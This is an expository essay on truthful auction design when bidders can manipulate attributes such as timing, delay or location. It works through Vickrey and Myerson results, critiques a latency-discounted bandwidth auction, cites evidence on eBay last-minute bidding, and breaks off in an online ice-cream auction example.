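# Truthful auctions when bidders can also manipulate their timing, delay or network position

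## Truthful auctions and the second thing a bidder can change

An auction is truthful if every bidder does best by stating honestly what the item is worth to it, whatever the other bidders do. Other names for this property are strategyproofness and dominant-strategy incentive compatibility. Bidders in a truthful auction don't need to guess their rivals' plans, and the seller can give the item to whoever values it most, since honest bids reveal who that is. Mechanism design is the study of how to get self-interested people to behave this way. A mechanism is a rule that turns reports and measurements into an allocation and payments.

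Classical auction theory mostly assumes each bidder has one private fact, its value, which is the most it would pay for the item. Real auctions often also depend on other facts about a bidder, called attributes here. A network operator may consider how long a bid takes to arrive, a delivery firm asks for a deadline, a stock exchange ranks orders by arrival time, and a seller who relies on word of mouth needs buyers to tell their contacts. Many proofs of truthfulness take attributes as given. A bidder who can wait, move, pay for a faster line or lie about an attribute may then gain by doing so, even where it could never gain by misstating its value.

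### The second-price auction

In 1961 the Columbia University economist William Vickrey proposed a sealed-bid auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. The idea helped earn him a Nobel Prize, as Scientific American's *How Honesty Won This Economist a Nobel Prize* recounts.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe bid for a painting that is worth 90 to Ana, 70 to Ben and 40 to Chloe. If all three bid their values, Ana wins, pays 70 and gains 20. No other bid would earn her more, because any bid above 70 still wins at a price of 70 and any bid below 70 loses the painting. Ben could win only by bidding more than 90, and he would then pay 90 and lose 20. Chloe would also have to bid more than 90 to win, and she would lose 50.

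Nisan, in *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)*, compares this rule with two more obvious ones. If the seller gives the painting to the highest bidder for free, everyone exaggerates. If the winner pays its own bid, Ana gains nothing by bidding 90, so she wants to bid just over 70, but she doesn't know the figure is 70. Under the second-price rule, a bidder's own bid determines only whether it wins and pays p, the highest rival bid, or loses and pays nothing. It wants to win exactly when its value is above p, and it can ensure this by bidding its value. As Parkes (2007) puts it in *Online Mechanisms*, the Vickrey auction is truthful "because an agent does not affect the price it faces".

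### Critical values

The argument holds even when the highest bidder loses. Suppose the seller is a town museum that favours residents by counting their bids at one and a half times face value. Ben is the only resident, so his bid of 70 counts as 105 and beats Ana's 90. The museum should charge him his critical value of 60, the lowest bid with which he would still have matched Ana (60 × 1.5 = 90). As before, his own bid does not affect this threshold and only determines whether he is above or below it.

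The general result applies when each bidder has a single private value v for winning, values losing at 0, and cares about nothing else in the outcome. An allocation rule is monotone in value if raising a bid never turns a win into a loss. As Nisan states the theorem, a mechanism in which losers pay nothing is truthful if and only if its allocation rule is monotone and every winner pays its critical value.

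One half of the proof repeats the argument for the second-price auction, with the critical value in place of p. The other half shows that no other rule is truthful. Suppose a bid of 50 wins at some price and a bid of 80 loses. A bidder with value 50 must not prefer losing, so the price is at most 50. A bidder with value 80 must not prefer to bid 50, so the price is at least 80. No price satisfies both conditions, so a truthful rule must be monotone. The payment must equal the critical value because a higher price would make some winners prefer to lose, and a lower one would make some losers prefer to overbid and win. The theorem also makes the auction individually rational, meaning that an honest participant never does worse than by staying out, since a winner never pays more than its value.

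The characterisation goes back to the economist Roger Myerson in 1981 and is still taught as Myerson's lemma, for instance in the University of Edinburgh's *agta lecture 17 single parameter domains* (2026). Sellers can favour residents, small firms or anyone else and keep the auction truthful, so long as raising a bid never makes a winner lose and each winner pays the threshold, the lowest bid that would still have won.

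### Adding an attribute

In the museum's auction, Ana's threshold depends on her residency. She has to bid 105 to match Ben as a non-resident, but only 70 as a resident. The museum's rule meets every condition of the theorem for both groups, yet Ana can still profit from manipulation without misstating her value. If she can pass for a resident, she wins at 70 and gains 20, whereas she gains nothing if she is honest about her residency.

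With all other bidders' reports fixed, let P(a) be the critical value of a bidder who presents attribute a, with P(a) infinite if no bid wins with that attribute. The critical-value theorem guarantees that a bidder cannot change P(a) through its bid, but it does not rule out the bidder changing its price by presenting a different attribute.

A setting is single-parameter here when a bidder can misrepresent only its value, and multi-parameter when it can also misrepresent at least one attribute. Researchers do not agree on an exact definition of either category or on which settings belong to each, according to *On the Computational Complexity of Mechanism Design* (2023). Because the definitions used here depend on what bidders can do, the same auction can be single-parameter in one place and multi-parameter in another. Alqithami (2026), in *Latency-Aware Resource Allocation over Heterogeneous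 Networks*, makes this distinction for a bandwidth auction. The auction is truthful in value while trusted infrastructure fixes each bidder's delay, but it becomes multi-parameter once bidders can influence that delay.

A bidder can misreport an attribute or actually change it. A customer who needs a parcel by Tuesday but writes "Thursday" on the form is misreporting, while a trader who holds an order back for a second or moves a server closer to the exchange is making a real change. Both replace P(a) with P(a′), so the price comparison is the same, but they require very different defences. A more accurate clock will expose a bidder who misstates when it sent a message, but not one who really waited before sending it. A real change may also be welcome. If Ana moves to the town, the museum has perhaps got what it wanted. It is harder to say who besides the traders benefits when they spend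 money on shaving microseconds off a cable route.

A bidder's reachable attributes are those it can present, by lying or by acting, and they depend on its true type. Parkes defines a set of available misreports for each true type. This set typically excludes arrival times earlier than the true one, because before then the bidder does not know its own value or has not heard of the auction.

Some of these changes are costly. In *Complexity of Mechanism Design with Signaling Costs*, Kephart and Conitzer (2015) let an agent of one type present itself as another at a cost, which they interpret as the effort needed to become indistinguishable from an agent of that type. In their example, an insurer sets a driving test. A safe driver needs no effort for a good result and 10 units for a perfect one, while a risky driver needs 15 and 30. The cost therefore depends on both the agent's true type and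 the type it presents. It can range from zero, where the agent can switch freely, to infinity, where the switch is impossible.

### The price test

To determine when a bidder can safely be honest about the attribute, we assume that the attribute does not affect the item's value to the bidder, that losers pay nothing, and that the rule is truthful in value for each attribute a bidder might present.

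Take a bidder with value v and true attribute a. Suppose it presents a′ at no cost. Because the rule is truthful in value whichever attribute it presents, its best bid is still v, so it is enough to look at the choice of attribute. Its profit is

max(0, v − P(a′)).

An honest bidder with value v gets a payoff of max(0, v − P(a)), where P(a) is the threshold its bid must beat. Switching from a to a′ changes that threshold to P(a′). A lower threshold never hurts the bidder, so honesty is at least as good as switching for every v exactly when P(a) ≤ P(a′). If P(a) > P(a′), a bidder whose value lies between the two thresholds loses the auction when honest but makes a profit by switching. A bidder with a higher value wins either way but pays less after switching.

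Now let the switch cost c. The profit from switching falls to max(0, v − P(a′)) − c, and the condition becomes

**P(a) ≤ P(a′) + c** for every reachable a′.

If this condition holds, winning with a′ costs at least as much in total as winning honestly, and losing with a′ wastes c. If it fails, a bidder with v = P(a) earns nothing by being honest but earns P(a) − P(a′) − c > 0 by switching to a′. If P(a) is infinite, any bidder with a value above P(a′) + c gains by switching. The condition is the same if the bidder pays c only when it wins.

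Suppose Ana can become a resident by renting a room for 25. Winning would then cost her 70 + 25 = 95, more than the painting is worth to her, so she stays honest. The museum's rule still fails the test, because an honest outsider must pay 105 to win. An outsider with a value of 100 would lose by being honest but gain 5 by renting the room. Honesty is best for every value only if the rent is at least 35. If the museum somehow knew that no outsider valued the painting above 95, a rent of 25 would be enough, but the auction would then be truthful only as long as the museum was right about the bidders.

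Thresholds also depend on the other bids, and truthfulness requires honesty to be a bidder's best choice whatever those bids are, so the inequality must hold for every set of rival reports. If it fails for any set, some bidder can gain from manipulation when facing those reports. The seller cannot infer from this how often such cases arise, or whether a bidder would recognise one in time to exploit it.

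The test follows directly from the critical-value theorem. The closest published result is a lemma in *Online Auctions with Re-usable Goods* (Hajiaghayi, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2005) for bidders who can tell only some lies. In the lemma, the price of an outcome may depend on the bidder's report, but it must be the lowest price at which a bidder of the reported type could have obtained that outcome through any lie available to it. The lemma has no cost term, and it covers outcomes beyond winning and losing.

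### Two consequences for prices

Bidders can change some attributes in only one direction. Suppose a ferry company sells places on an evening sailing at a price that depends on when the request comes in. A traveller who is ready to book at ten can wait until eleven, but one who learns of the trip at eleven cannot send a request at ten. The sailing is the same for everyone, so the time of the request does not affect what a place is worth.

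| Hour of request | Price | Lowest price open to a traveller ready at that hour |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 50 | 50 |
| 10 | 60 | 55 |
| 11 | 55 | 55 |
| 12 | 70 | 70 |

The price drop from ten to eleven rewards waiting. A traveller who is ready at ten and values the trip at 80 saves 5 by waiting, and one who values it at 57 gets a place only by waiting. The increases from nine to ten and from eleven to twelve do no harm, because nobody can move to an earlier hour. So if bidders lose nothing by moving an attribute in one direction, the price must not fall in that direction. The company can fix its schedule by charging the prices in the right-hand column. If every traveller would pay at least 5 to avoid an hour's wait, the original schedule was already safe, since 60 ≤ 55 + 5.

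The drawback of this repair is that, at a price of 55, more travellers qualify at ten o'clock, and the company needs places for them. Hajiaghayi and colleagues note that several earlier auctions were safe against mistimed bids because their prices never fell over time. For the reusable time slots they study, they find the requirement that prices never fall too restrictive to guarantee a fixed share of the best achievable value, so they use prices that depend on the bidder's arrival and departure times.

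Bidders can change other attributes freely in either direction. If the ferry company sells the same place for 50 on one website and 54 on another, and switching takes no effort, everybody buys at 50. The test requires P(a) ≤ P(a′) and P(a′) ≤ P(a), so the two prices are equal. This is the classical case, in which a bidder can report anything, and Hajiaghayi and colleagues use their lemma to derive the standard conclusion that a bidder's price cannot depend on its own report. A bidder wins when its value exceeds P, so if P does not depend on the attribute, neither does the decision about who wins. For example, a museum that cannot tell residents from visitors has no way to favour residents in a truthful auction.

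Switching costs loosen this requirement. If switching websites takes trouble worth 4 in either direction, the prices may differ by up to 4. If an attribute has many levels, and each step costs 4 and the costs add up, prices may differ by up to 4 between neighboring levels and so by a large amount between the lowest and highest. A seller who wants an attribute to count for more than that can change the prices, block bidders from switching to some attributes, or make switching more expensive, for example by inspecting claims and fining false ones.

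### Where the assumptions fail

The condition that losers pay nothing also rules out paying losers, and Parkes gives an example without this condition. A bidder values an item at $10 and is either impatient, wanting it only in period 1, or patient, willing to take it in period 1 or 2. A patient bidder can pretend to be impatient but not the reverse. The seller charges an impatient bidder $8, never sells to a patient one, and pays the patient bidder $100 for losing, which few sellers are likely to want to do. This mechanism fails the price test, because lying lowers a patient bidder's threshold from infinity to $8. It is still truthful, because a patient bidder who lies gives up the $100 and gains only $2.

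Deadlines break a different assumption, because a deadline affects what the service is worth. Suppose a parcel is worth 30 to a customer if it arrives by Tuesday and nothing afterwards, and the carrier charges 18 for Tuesday delivery and 10 for Thursday. A customer who falsely claims a Thursday deadline and receives the parcel on Thursday has paid 10 for something worthless, while honesty would have earned 30 − 18 = 12. The price test still counts this as a fault, because Thursday is a reachable claim with a price 8 lower. The lie is more profitable than honesty only if parcels sent at the Thursday price often arrive by Tuesday. If they do so with probability q, the lie earns 30q − 10 on average, which exceeds 12 when q is above roughly 0.73.

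For such attributes, the comparison has to cover the whole outcome, including what the bidder receives, when they receive it and the price. The seller can therefore also use the timing of delivery to encourage honesty. A carrier that holds every Thursday parcel until Thursday can keep its discount and still get honest answers, but parcels that are ready earlier have to wait in a depot.

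## A bandwidth auction that weights bids by network delay

The ferry company's timetable failed where the price fell from one hour to the next, because travellers could wait for the lower price. A bandwidth auction that Alqithami proposed in April 2026 has the same flaw over milliseconds, unless someone other than the bidders controls when bids arrive.

Alqithami considers networks whose users sit at very different distances from the auctioneer. A message between neighbouring satellites takes about 2 milliseconds (ms), a message across an ocean can take 89 ms, and one from Mars takes minutes. If the auctioneer sells a block of bandwidth as soon as the first bids come in, nearby users win because of their location. They earn a timing rent, the profit a bidder can gain only by changing when its message arrives, and their rivals will pay for faster links to get a share of it. An auctioneer can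 prevent this by holding every bid until a common deadline. Alqithami's Lorentz-Invariant Auction is meant to avoid that wait by correcting for distance in the price instead.

### Slack, score and payment

The auctioneer announces a clearing horizon H, the moment at which it decides using the bids that have arrived. It then works out the earliest moment at which each bid could have reached it. For a bid that leaves at time τ on a route that takes d, this is τ + d. The time from then until the horizon is the bid's slack:

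**δ = H − (τ + d)**

A satellite 1.8 ms away that bids 50 ms before the horizon has 48.2 ms of slack. A bidder 75 ms away that bids at the same moment misses the auction.

A bid of b from a bidder with slack δ gets the score b × e^(−λδ), where λ is a discount rate that the auctioneer chooses. The highest score wins. The winner pays its critical value, which is the highest rival score times e^(λδ), where δ is the winner's own slack. More slack therefore lowers a bidder's score and raises the price it pays if it wins.

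Alqithami illustrates the rule with λ = 0.05 per ms, a nearby bidder with value 100 and slack 10 ms, and a distant bidder with value 120 and slack 0. Under a first-come rule, the nearby bidder wins. Under the new rule, the nearby bidder scores 60.7 and the distant one 120, so the distant bidder wins and pays 60.7. The distant bidder would also win an ordinary second-price auction at the horizon, but would pay 100. In this example, the distant bidder wins because the auctioneer waits for its bid, and the discount only lowers the price it pays.

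The name comes from special relativity. Observers who move relative to one another can disagree about whether two distant events happened at the same time, but they agree on how much time passed on any one clock. Slack is time on the auctioneer's clock, so everyone agrees on it. Alqithami points out that a working system needs only good estimates of network delay, not relativity.

### The argument for an exponential discount

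To justify e^(−λδ) over a simpler discount, Alqithami lists conditions on the weight φ(δ) that a bid receives. The weight must depend only on the slack δ, change continuously, equal 1 when slack is 0, and fall as slack grows. It must also satisfy the product rule φ(x + y) = φ(x)φ(y).

Only exponentials meet all these conditions. Let r be the weight at 1 ms. Splitting the millisecond into n equal parts gives φ(1/n)ⁿ = r, so φ(1/n) = r^(1/n) and φ(m/n) = r^(m/n) for every fraction m/n. By continuity, φ(δ) = r^δ for every δ. Since r lies between 0 and 1, it equals e^(−λ) for some positive λ, so φ(δ) = e^(−λδ). A linear discount 1 − cδ fails the product rule because (1 − cx)(1 − cy) exceeds 1 − c(x + y) by c²xy.

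The product rule is the debatable part. Alqithami justifies it by saying that splitting a route into two segments should not change a bid's weight. That would make sense for delay, which adds up along a route, but slack is the time that remains after the journey. A better argument for the rule is that moving the horizon would not change the winner or the price. If the auctioneer moved it 10 ms later and nobody changed their bid, every slack would grow by 10 ms and every score would shrink by the same factor. With a linear discount, the outcome could change. At c = 0.04 per ms, a bid of 120 with 4 ms of slack scores 100.8 and beats a bid of 100 with no slack, which scores 100. If the horizon moves 10 ms later, the scores become 52.8 and 60, so the other bidder wins.

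So the exponential is a sensible choice for an auctioneer who wants weights to fall with slack. The theorem assumes, without proving, that they should.

### What holds when slack is fixed

If bidders can't change their slack, each has a constant weight, and the auction works like the museum's rule for residents. Raising a bid raises its score and winners pay their critical values, so the auction is truthful in value and individually rational.

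The discount can still send the bandwidth to the wrong bidder, and Alqithami bounds the loss. Let Δ be the largest difference between two bidders' slacks. Suppose bidder i has the highest value among those whose bids arrive in time, but j wins. Then j's score is at least as high as i's:

v_j e^(−λδ_j) ≥ v_i e^(−λδ_i), so v_j ≥ v_i e^(−λ(δ_i − δ_j)) ≥ v_i e^(−λΔ).

The winner's value is thus at least e^(−λΔ) times the best available. At λ = 1 per second, Alqithami's main setting, this guarantees 95% of the best value on a simulated satellite network, where slacks typically differ by up to 51 ms, and 98.7% on a ground network, where they differ by up to 13 ms. On a deep-space network, the spread is about 19 minutes and the guarantee is practically zero.

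A stronger discount can substantially reduce the winners' combined value even over short distances. Alqithami extends the auction to several identical items by selling them to the bidders with the highest scores, and gives an example with two items and λ = 0.05 per ms. Bidders with values of 90 and 80 and slacks of 5 and 2 ms beat bidders with values of 120 and 100 and slacks of 30 and 10 ms. The winners' combined value is 170, out of a possible 220.

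### A bidder who waits

Any bidder can reduce its slack by sending its bid later, and Alqithami proves that some bidders gain by doing so. If c is the highest rival score, a bidder with slack δ must bid at least ce^(λδ) to win, but with a smaller slack δ′ it needs to bid only ce^(λδ′). Every bidder can therefore lower its threshold by waiting, so the rule fails the price test. A bidder whose value lies between the two thresholds gains by waiting.

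Suppose again that λ = 0.05 per ms. Bidder A has a value of 120 and a slack of 10 ms, and bidder B has a value of 100 and no slack. A scores 120 × e^(−0.5) = 72.8 and B scores 100, so A loses although it values the bandwidth more. Exaggerating its bid would not help A, because it would have to bid above 164.9 to win and would then pay 164.9, which is 44.9 more than the bandwidth is worth to it. If A instead sends its truthful bid 10 ms later, it scores 120, wins, pays 100 and gains 20.

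Suppose delays are perfectly predictable and bids are sealed, so that rivals cannot react. Every bidder then does best to have its bid arrive exactly at the horizon, whatever the others do, because this gives it the lowest threshold for any set of rival scores. If everyone does this, all slacks are zero and all weights are 1, so the discount affects only when bids arrive, and the Lorentz-Invariant Auction becomes an ordinary second-price auction at the horizon. Distance no longer matters, because a distant bidder can send its bid earlier, and the bandwidth goes to whoever values it most.

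### Waiting when messages can be late

On a real network, aiming for the exact horizon is dangerous. Suppose each message takes some random extra time on top of its earliest possible arrival, following an exponential distribution with a mean of 1 ms. Hold the best rival score at 100. If A chooses a slack of s ms, its bid arrives in time with probability 1 − e^(−s), and its average gain is

**(1 − e^(−s)) × (120 − 100e^(0.05s))**

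as long as its value covers the price. The paper does not contain this calculation, but it follows from the paper's definitions.

| Slack A chooses (ms) | Chance of arriving in time | Price if A wins | A's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 39% | 102.5 | 6.9 |
| 1 | 63% | 105.1 | 9.4 |
| 1.25 | 71% | 106.4 | 9.7 |
| 2 | 86% | 110.5 | 8.2 |
| 3 | 95% | 116.2 | 3.6 |
| 10 | almost certain | cannot win profitably | 0 |

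A's gain peaks at about 9.7, near 1.25 ms. At that point, A misses the horizon in 29% of auctions, and a rival takes the bandwidth. In an ordinary second-price auction with the same horizon, A would send its bid in good time and gain almost 20. The discount therefore cuts A's profit by about half and makes the network lose its best buyer in the auctions A misses.

A weaker discount does less damage. At λ = 1 per second, fifty times lower, A's best slack is about 5.3 ms, and A misses only one auction in two hundred. A still reduces its slack as far as the discount makes worthwhile.

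The same arithmetic shows that bidders again have an incentive to buy better connections. Under the stronger discount, if A gets a line whose random delay averages 0.1 ms instead of 1 ms, it can aim for a slack of about 0.36 ms, and its average gain rises from 9.7 to 17.7. Bidders who choose their own sending times would therefore still spend on predictability, even if the auction discourages spending on speed, as Alqithami hopes.

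Being able to bid late is also valuable apart from any discount. In *Latency Advantages in Common-Value Auctions* (2025), two bidders compete for an item worth the same to both. One has a faster connection, so it can bid later, when it knows more about the item's value. As its speed advantage grows, its profit rises and the seller's revenue falls. If its late bids sometimes fail to arrive, the bidders still behave in much the same way, but the slower one then makes some profit too.

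Participants in the Ethereum blockchain make a similar choice with real money. One participant at a time acts as the proposer and publishes the next block of transactions, and others vote for it if it reaches them within four seconds. Waiting gives the proposer time to find more profitable transactions. *Time is Money* (2023) found that publishing late was profitable but that proposers were not yet taking full advantage of it. According to *Let Leaders Play Games* (2026), delay leads to more missed blocks, though the more sophisticated proposers have tuned their timing to limit these losses.

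### Last-minute bidding on eBay and Amazon

The best evidence that ordinary people respond to such incentives comes from online auctions around 2000. eBay and Amazon ran nearly identical second-price auctions. Each bidder entered the most they would pay, and the site bid on their behalf. The bidder with the highest maximum won and paid a small increment above the second-highest maximum. But eBay's auctions ended at a fixed time, while Amazon's continued until ten minutes had passed without a bid.

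Roth and Ockenfels (2002), in *Last-Minute Bidding and the Rules for Ending Second-Price Auctions*, compared 240 eBay auctions with 240 Amazon auctions from the winter of 1999–2000. On each site, half the auctions were for computers and half for antiques. The 480 auctions had 2,279 bidders, and the study recorded how long before the deadline each one placed their last bid. On Amazon, where a late bid extended the deadline, this time was measured from the deadline in force just before the bid.

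| Auctions with a bid in the | eBay | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| last five minutes, computers | 40% | about 3% |
| last five minutes, antiques | 59% | about 3% |
| last minute, both categories | 89 of 240 | 1 of 240 |
| last ten seconds, both categories | 29 of 240 | 0 of 240 |

Procrastination would have produced late bids on both sites. It also would not explain why more experienced bidders, judged by their feedback ratings, bid later on eBay but somewhat earlier on Amazon.

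eBay's late bidders knew that they might miss the deadline. Roth and Ockenfels sent a questionnaire to 368 of them, and about a fifth replied. Of those, 91% said they typically planned to bid late, and 86% had at least once started a bid that failed to arrive before the close. Software did not remove the risk. eSnipe, a service that placed bids automatically a few seconds before the end, reported that 4.5% of its bids failed in September 2000.

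Buyers and sellers had chosen their site, so the users of the two sites may have differed in other ways. *An experimental analysis of ending rules in Internet auctions* (Ariely, Ockenfels and Roth, 2005) removed this problem by randomly assigning people to different ending rules in a laboratory. Pairs of bidders competed for an artificial item worth between $6 and $10 to each of them, and played repeatedly against changing opponents. At first, about 40% bid in the final stage under every rule. By the eighteenth auction, that share had fallen to about 10% where a late bid extended the auction. With a fixed end, it had risen to 50% when a late bid had a one-in-five chance of failing, and to 80% when there was no such risk. As in the calculation for A, bidders were more likely to wait when waiting was safer.

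Lost bids also caused more items to go to the bidder who valued them less. Among experienced players under the fixed deadline, the bidder with the higher value won 98% of the time when late bids always arrived, but 88% when a fifth of them failed to arrive.

Bidders in the Lorentz-Invariant Auction have a different reason to wait than bidders on eBay. Ockenfels and Roth (2006), in *Late and multiple bidding in second price Internet auctions*, model an eBay auction in which early bids always arrive and last-moment bids arrive with probability p below 1. They prove that no single strategy is best against every opponent. Suppose an item is worth $50 to a buyer, the opening bid and the increment are both $1, and p is 0.9. If a rival opens at $1 and bids far more than $50 as soon as somebody outbids them, the buyer earns nothing by bidding early and an average of 0.9 × 48 = $43.20 by bidding at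 the last moment. If the rival never bids, the buyer earns $49 by bidding early and an average of only $44.10 by bidding late. Waiting on eBay helps because it leaves the rival no time to respond, so its value depends on how the rival would have responded. In the Lorentz-Invariant Auction, the score itself rewards waiting against any rival, even one who submitted a sealed bid long ago.

Amazon's automatic extension would therefore not work in a bandwidth auction. It removes the advantage of surprise by giving others time to answer a late bid. If a bandwidth auctioneer extended the horizon, every slack would grow by the same amount, and the last bid to arrive would still have the largest weight.

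eBay itself is now trying out Amazon's approach. Shopifreaks, in *eBay applies Extended Bidding to every auction in Australia on August 17* (2026), reported that any bid in the last minute would reset the remaining time to 60 seconds. In the United States the feature is still a test in some categories, according to eBay's help page as Steiner (2026) quotes it in *Is eBay Extended Bidding Bad for Buyers?*. One reason for a platform to make the change is that last-second defeats drive away newcomers. Backus, Blake and colleagues (2015), in *Is Sniping A Problem For Online Auction Markets?*, estimate that new eBay buyers who lose this way are between 4 and 18% less likely to come back.

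### The simulations

Alqithami ran the auction on three simulated networks. The first has 200 satellites in ten orbital planes, modelled on Starlink, with delays of about 2 to 47 ms. The second has 100 internet hubs on the ground, with delays of up to 89 ms. The third has 30 deep-space nodes, with delays of tens of minutes to the farthest. Each auction had 10 to 50 bidders, at random locations and with values drawn uniformly from 0 to 1000. Alqithami set the horizon so that about 95% of bids could arrive in time, and ran 52,500 auctions in the main experiment.

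To measure timing rent, Alqithami defines the Latency Arbitrage Index as the largest average gain each bidder could get by cutting its delay, averaged over all bidders. Suppose a bidder with value 100 bids 80 in an auction where winners pay their own bid. If cutting its delay by 1 ms raises its chance of winning from 60% to 65%, its average profit rises by 1, from 12 to 13.

These results are for the Starlink network with 50 bidders. Value achieved is the winner's value as a share of the highest value among all bidders.

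| Mechanism | Value achieved | Latency Arbitrage Index | Clearing time (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | 0.505 | 314.95 | 18.65 |
| Batches of 10 ms | 0.710 | 235.24 | 28.65 |
| Batches of 50 ms | 0.994 | 1.56 | 66.24 |
| Second-price auction at the horizon | 0.999 | 0.026 | 69.21 |
| Lorentz-Invariant Auction, λ = 1 per second | 0.997 | 0.000 | 68.97 |

The first-come rule does badly because distance and value are unrelated in the simulation. The winner is effectively a random bidder, whose value is 500 on average, while the highest value among fifty bidders is about 980. Any rule that waits for most of the bids does far better.

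The Lorentz-Invariant Auction barely improves on plain waiting. It clears 0.24 ms sooner on the Starlink network and 0.05 ms sooner on the ground network (16.13 against 16.18 ms), where it achieves 0.9988 of the best value, compared with 0.9990 for plain waiting. Alqithami attributes the time saved to stopping at the last feasible arrival instead of the horizon. The discount does not contribute to this saving, because an ordinary second-price auction that stopped at the same moment would save as much time.

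Alqithami also gives a theoretical argument against waiting for distant bids. Suppose a nearby bidder values a resource at 1 and a distant one at 10, and the resource loses nine-tenths of its value before the distant bid arrives. An auctioneer who waits gets a value of 1, but so does one who sells at once to the nearby bidder. The example therefore shows that distance reduces value, but not that any alternative is better than waiting.

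The good results on value are also partly due to a mild discount. At λ = 1 per second, 50 ms of slack lowers a score by only 5%. Alqithami advises setting λ on the order of the inverse of the median slack. When slacks are tens of milliseconds, λ would be tens per second, far above the range of 0.25 to 2 that the simulations cover. Both the loss of value and the reward for waiting would be larger at those settings.

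Even with the mild discount, a bidder can gain a lot by waiting. Against a rival score of 940, a bidder with 50 ms of slack has to pay 988, while one with no slack pays 940, a difference of 48. With fifty bidders and values of up to 1000, the top two values are only about 20 apart on average, so waiting could be worth more than the profit a winner usually makes in a second-price auction. The simulation draws sending times at random, so it cannot show bidders exploiting this.

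On the deep-space network, the auction achieved only 0.769 of the best value with 10 bidders, rising to 0.946 with 50 and 0.996 with 1,000. Over the main experiment, it fell short of plain waiting by about 0.11. At λ = 1 per second, a bid that arrives ten seconds earlier than another must be 22,000 times higher to get the same score, so arrival time matters far more than value. Larger markets probably do better because someone with a high value is likely to be among the last to arrive. Alqithami acknowledges that the auction is weakest in small markets with extreme delays.

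### What the Latency Arbitrage Index leaves out

The index counts only gains from a shorter delay. With the sending time unchanged, a shorter delay means an earlier arrival and more slack, which raises the bidder's threshold in the Lorentz-Invariant Auction. Arriving earlier therefore helps only if the bid would otherwise have missed the horizon. The simulations could hardly have produced a score that wasn't zero or very close to it, because that result follows almost directly from the rule.

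The index records no gain for A from a faster line, which would lower the score still further. It counts only gains from arriving earlier, so it misses the 20 that A earns by waiting. The second-price auction at the horizon scores slightly worse, at 0.026, even though its bidders gain nothing by waiting. A fair comparison would measure the largest gain from any change in arrival time, earlier or later. The ranking on timing rent would then very likely reverse.

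### Fixing slack from outside

To address such waiting, Alqithami requires trusted infrastructure to fix each slack, and leaves designing a mechanism for bidders who can shape their own slack to future work. The formal model lets each bidder choose when to send, at any time after it learns its value, but the truthfulness theorem takes the resulting slacks as given.

In the proposed deployment, a network operator publishes the horizon in advance and accepts only signed bids. It records when and where (the ingress point) each bid enters its network. It maintains a model of delays from its own measurements, computes each bid's slack, runs the auction and logs the results for later audit. Alternatively, bidders can attach signed evidence of their sending time.

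The auction can tolerate small errors in the delay measurements. If each estimate is off by at most ε, the guarantee on value weakens only from e^(−λΔ) to e^(−λ(Δ + 2ε)). An error common to all bidders, such as a slow clock at the auctioneer, cancels out. In simulations with errors of up to 10 ms, the auction kept more than 99.6% of the best value on the Starlink and ground networks, even when the errors grew with distance. This was an easy test, because at λ = 1 per second a 10 ms error changes a score by only 1%.

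Accurate measurement is a different matter from control, and ingress records supply mostly the former.

| What a bidder might do | Does authenticated ingress prevent it? |
|---|---|
| State a false sending time | Yes, if the operator relies on its own receipt time |
| Claim to enter the network somewhere else | Yes |
| Pick a slower route inside the network | Yes, if the operator assigns the route |
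| Hold the bid back, or send it to the ingress point over a slow private line | No |
| Connect through a more distant ingress point | Only if the operator assigns the ingress point |
| Bid under several names from several places | Only if the operator also verifies identities |

In the formula δ = H − (τ + d), the operator can determine d, the delay through its own network, but the bidder still chooses the sending time τ. If A actually waits 10 ms, every timestamp is correct and every signature is valid, yet A still gains 20.

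The operator could remove this choice by replacing τ with a common reference time, such as the opening of the auction. Slack would then depend only on where a bidder is connected, and bidders would gain nothing by waiting. The theorem would apply if bidders could not change their connection. If they could, they could lower their price by moving farther away. For example, if the rival score is 100 and λ = 0.05 per ms, a bidder with 10 ms of slack has a threshold of 164.9, and adding 10 ms of delay lowers it to 100. By the price test, honesty is safe only if adding that delay costs at least 64.9, and renting a distant server may cost much less.

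An operator that cannot control its customers' connections can set λ to zero, so that slack affects neither the winner nor the price. The mechanism is then a second-price auction at the horizon. On the simulated Starlink network, this auction takes a quarter of a millisecond longer and achieves slightly more value.

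## Time slots sold to bidders who come and go

When a second-price auction closes at a fixed time, bidders gain nothing by timing their bids, because they all compete at once. A seller of processor time or café WiFi cannot wait to gather all its buyers, because any hour that nobody uses is wasted. It has to allocate each hour as it comes, before it knows who will want the next one. Buyers who can wait can therefore partly choose which rivals they face. Researchers call the study of such markets online mechanism design, because the seller decides while bids are still coming in.

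### Waiting for a cheaper connection

Friedman and Parkes (2002), in *Pricing WiFi at Starbucks*, consider a café whose wireless hub can serve m customers at once. The café learns about customers only when they ask to connect. If the current price is high, a customer may wait to ask, hoping that somebody leaves. Prices that only rise would remove this incentive to wait, but a café that stays open for years cannot keep raising its prices.

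Waiting is also pointless if the hub can switch customers on and off freely and each customer values every minute online equally. The café can hold a separate auction each minute, connect the m highest bidders and charge each the highest losing bid. Sitting out one minute does not lower the price of the next. The difficulty starts when a customer wants only one slot and can take it at various times, or when the hub cannot interrupt a customer once it has connected them.

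A fixed price also avoids the problem, and Friedman and Parkes estimate how much value it loses. In their model, customers arrive at random, stay for random lengths of time and have values spread evenly between 0 and 1. They compare the fixed price with a café that always gives its one connection to the customer with the highest value, interrupting others at will. The best fixed price achieved 3% less value than this when demand was light and 10% less when it was heavy, so a more elaborate auction could add little value in this model. But the café needs to know its demand, since the best price ranged from 0.02 to 0.71.

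*Approximately Efficient Online Mechanism Design* uses a coffeehouse example to show that a seller with good forecasts can do better than by charging a fixed price. The guarantee of honesty is weaker, though, because customers may still gain a little by lying, and that gain is sure to be small only if they share the same forecasts and expect each other to be honest.

### An ice-cream seller's two auctions

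Parkes illustrates the timing problem with Jane, who can make one ice cream cone an hour and has no freezer. He writes each buyer's type as (arrival, departure, value), and the three buyers have types (1, 2, 100), (1, 2, 80) and (2, 2, 60). Buyers 1 and 2 would take a cone in either hour, while buyer 3 wants one only in hour 2.

Suppose Jane runs a second-price auction for one cone every hour. If everybody is honest, buyer 1 wins in hour 1, pays 80 and gains 20, and buyer 2 wins in hour 2 and pays 60. But buyer 1 can do better by bidding 61. Buyer 2 then wins the first cone for 61, and buyer 1 wins the second for 60, which doubles buyer 1's gain to 40. Buyer 1 can also gain 40 by staying away until hour 2. Buyer 2 then gets the first cone for nothing, and buyer 1 again pays 60 for the second.

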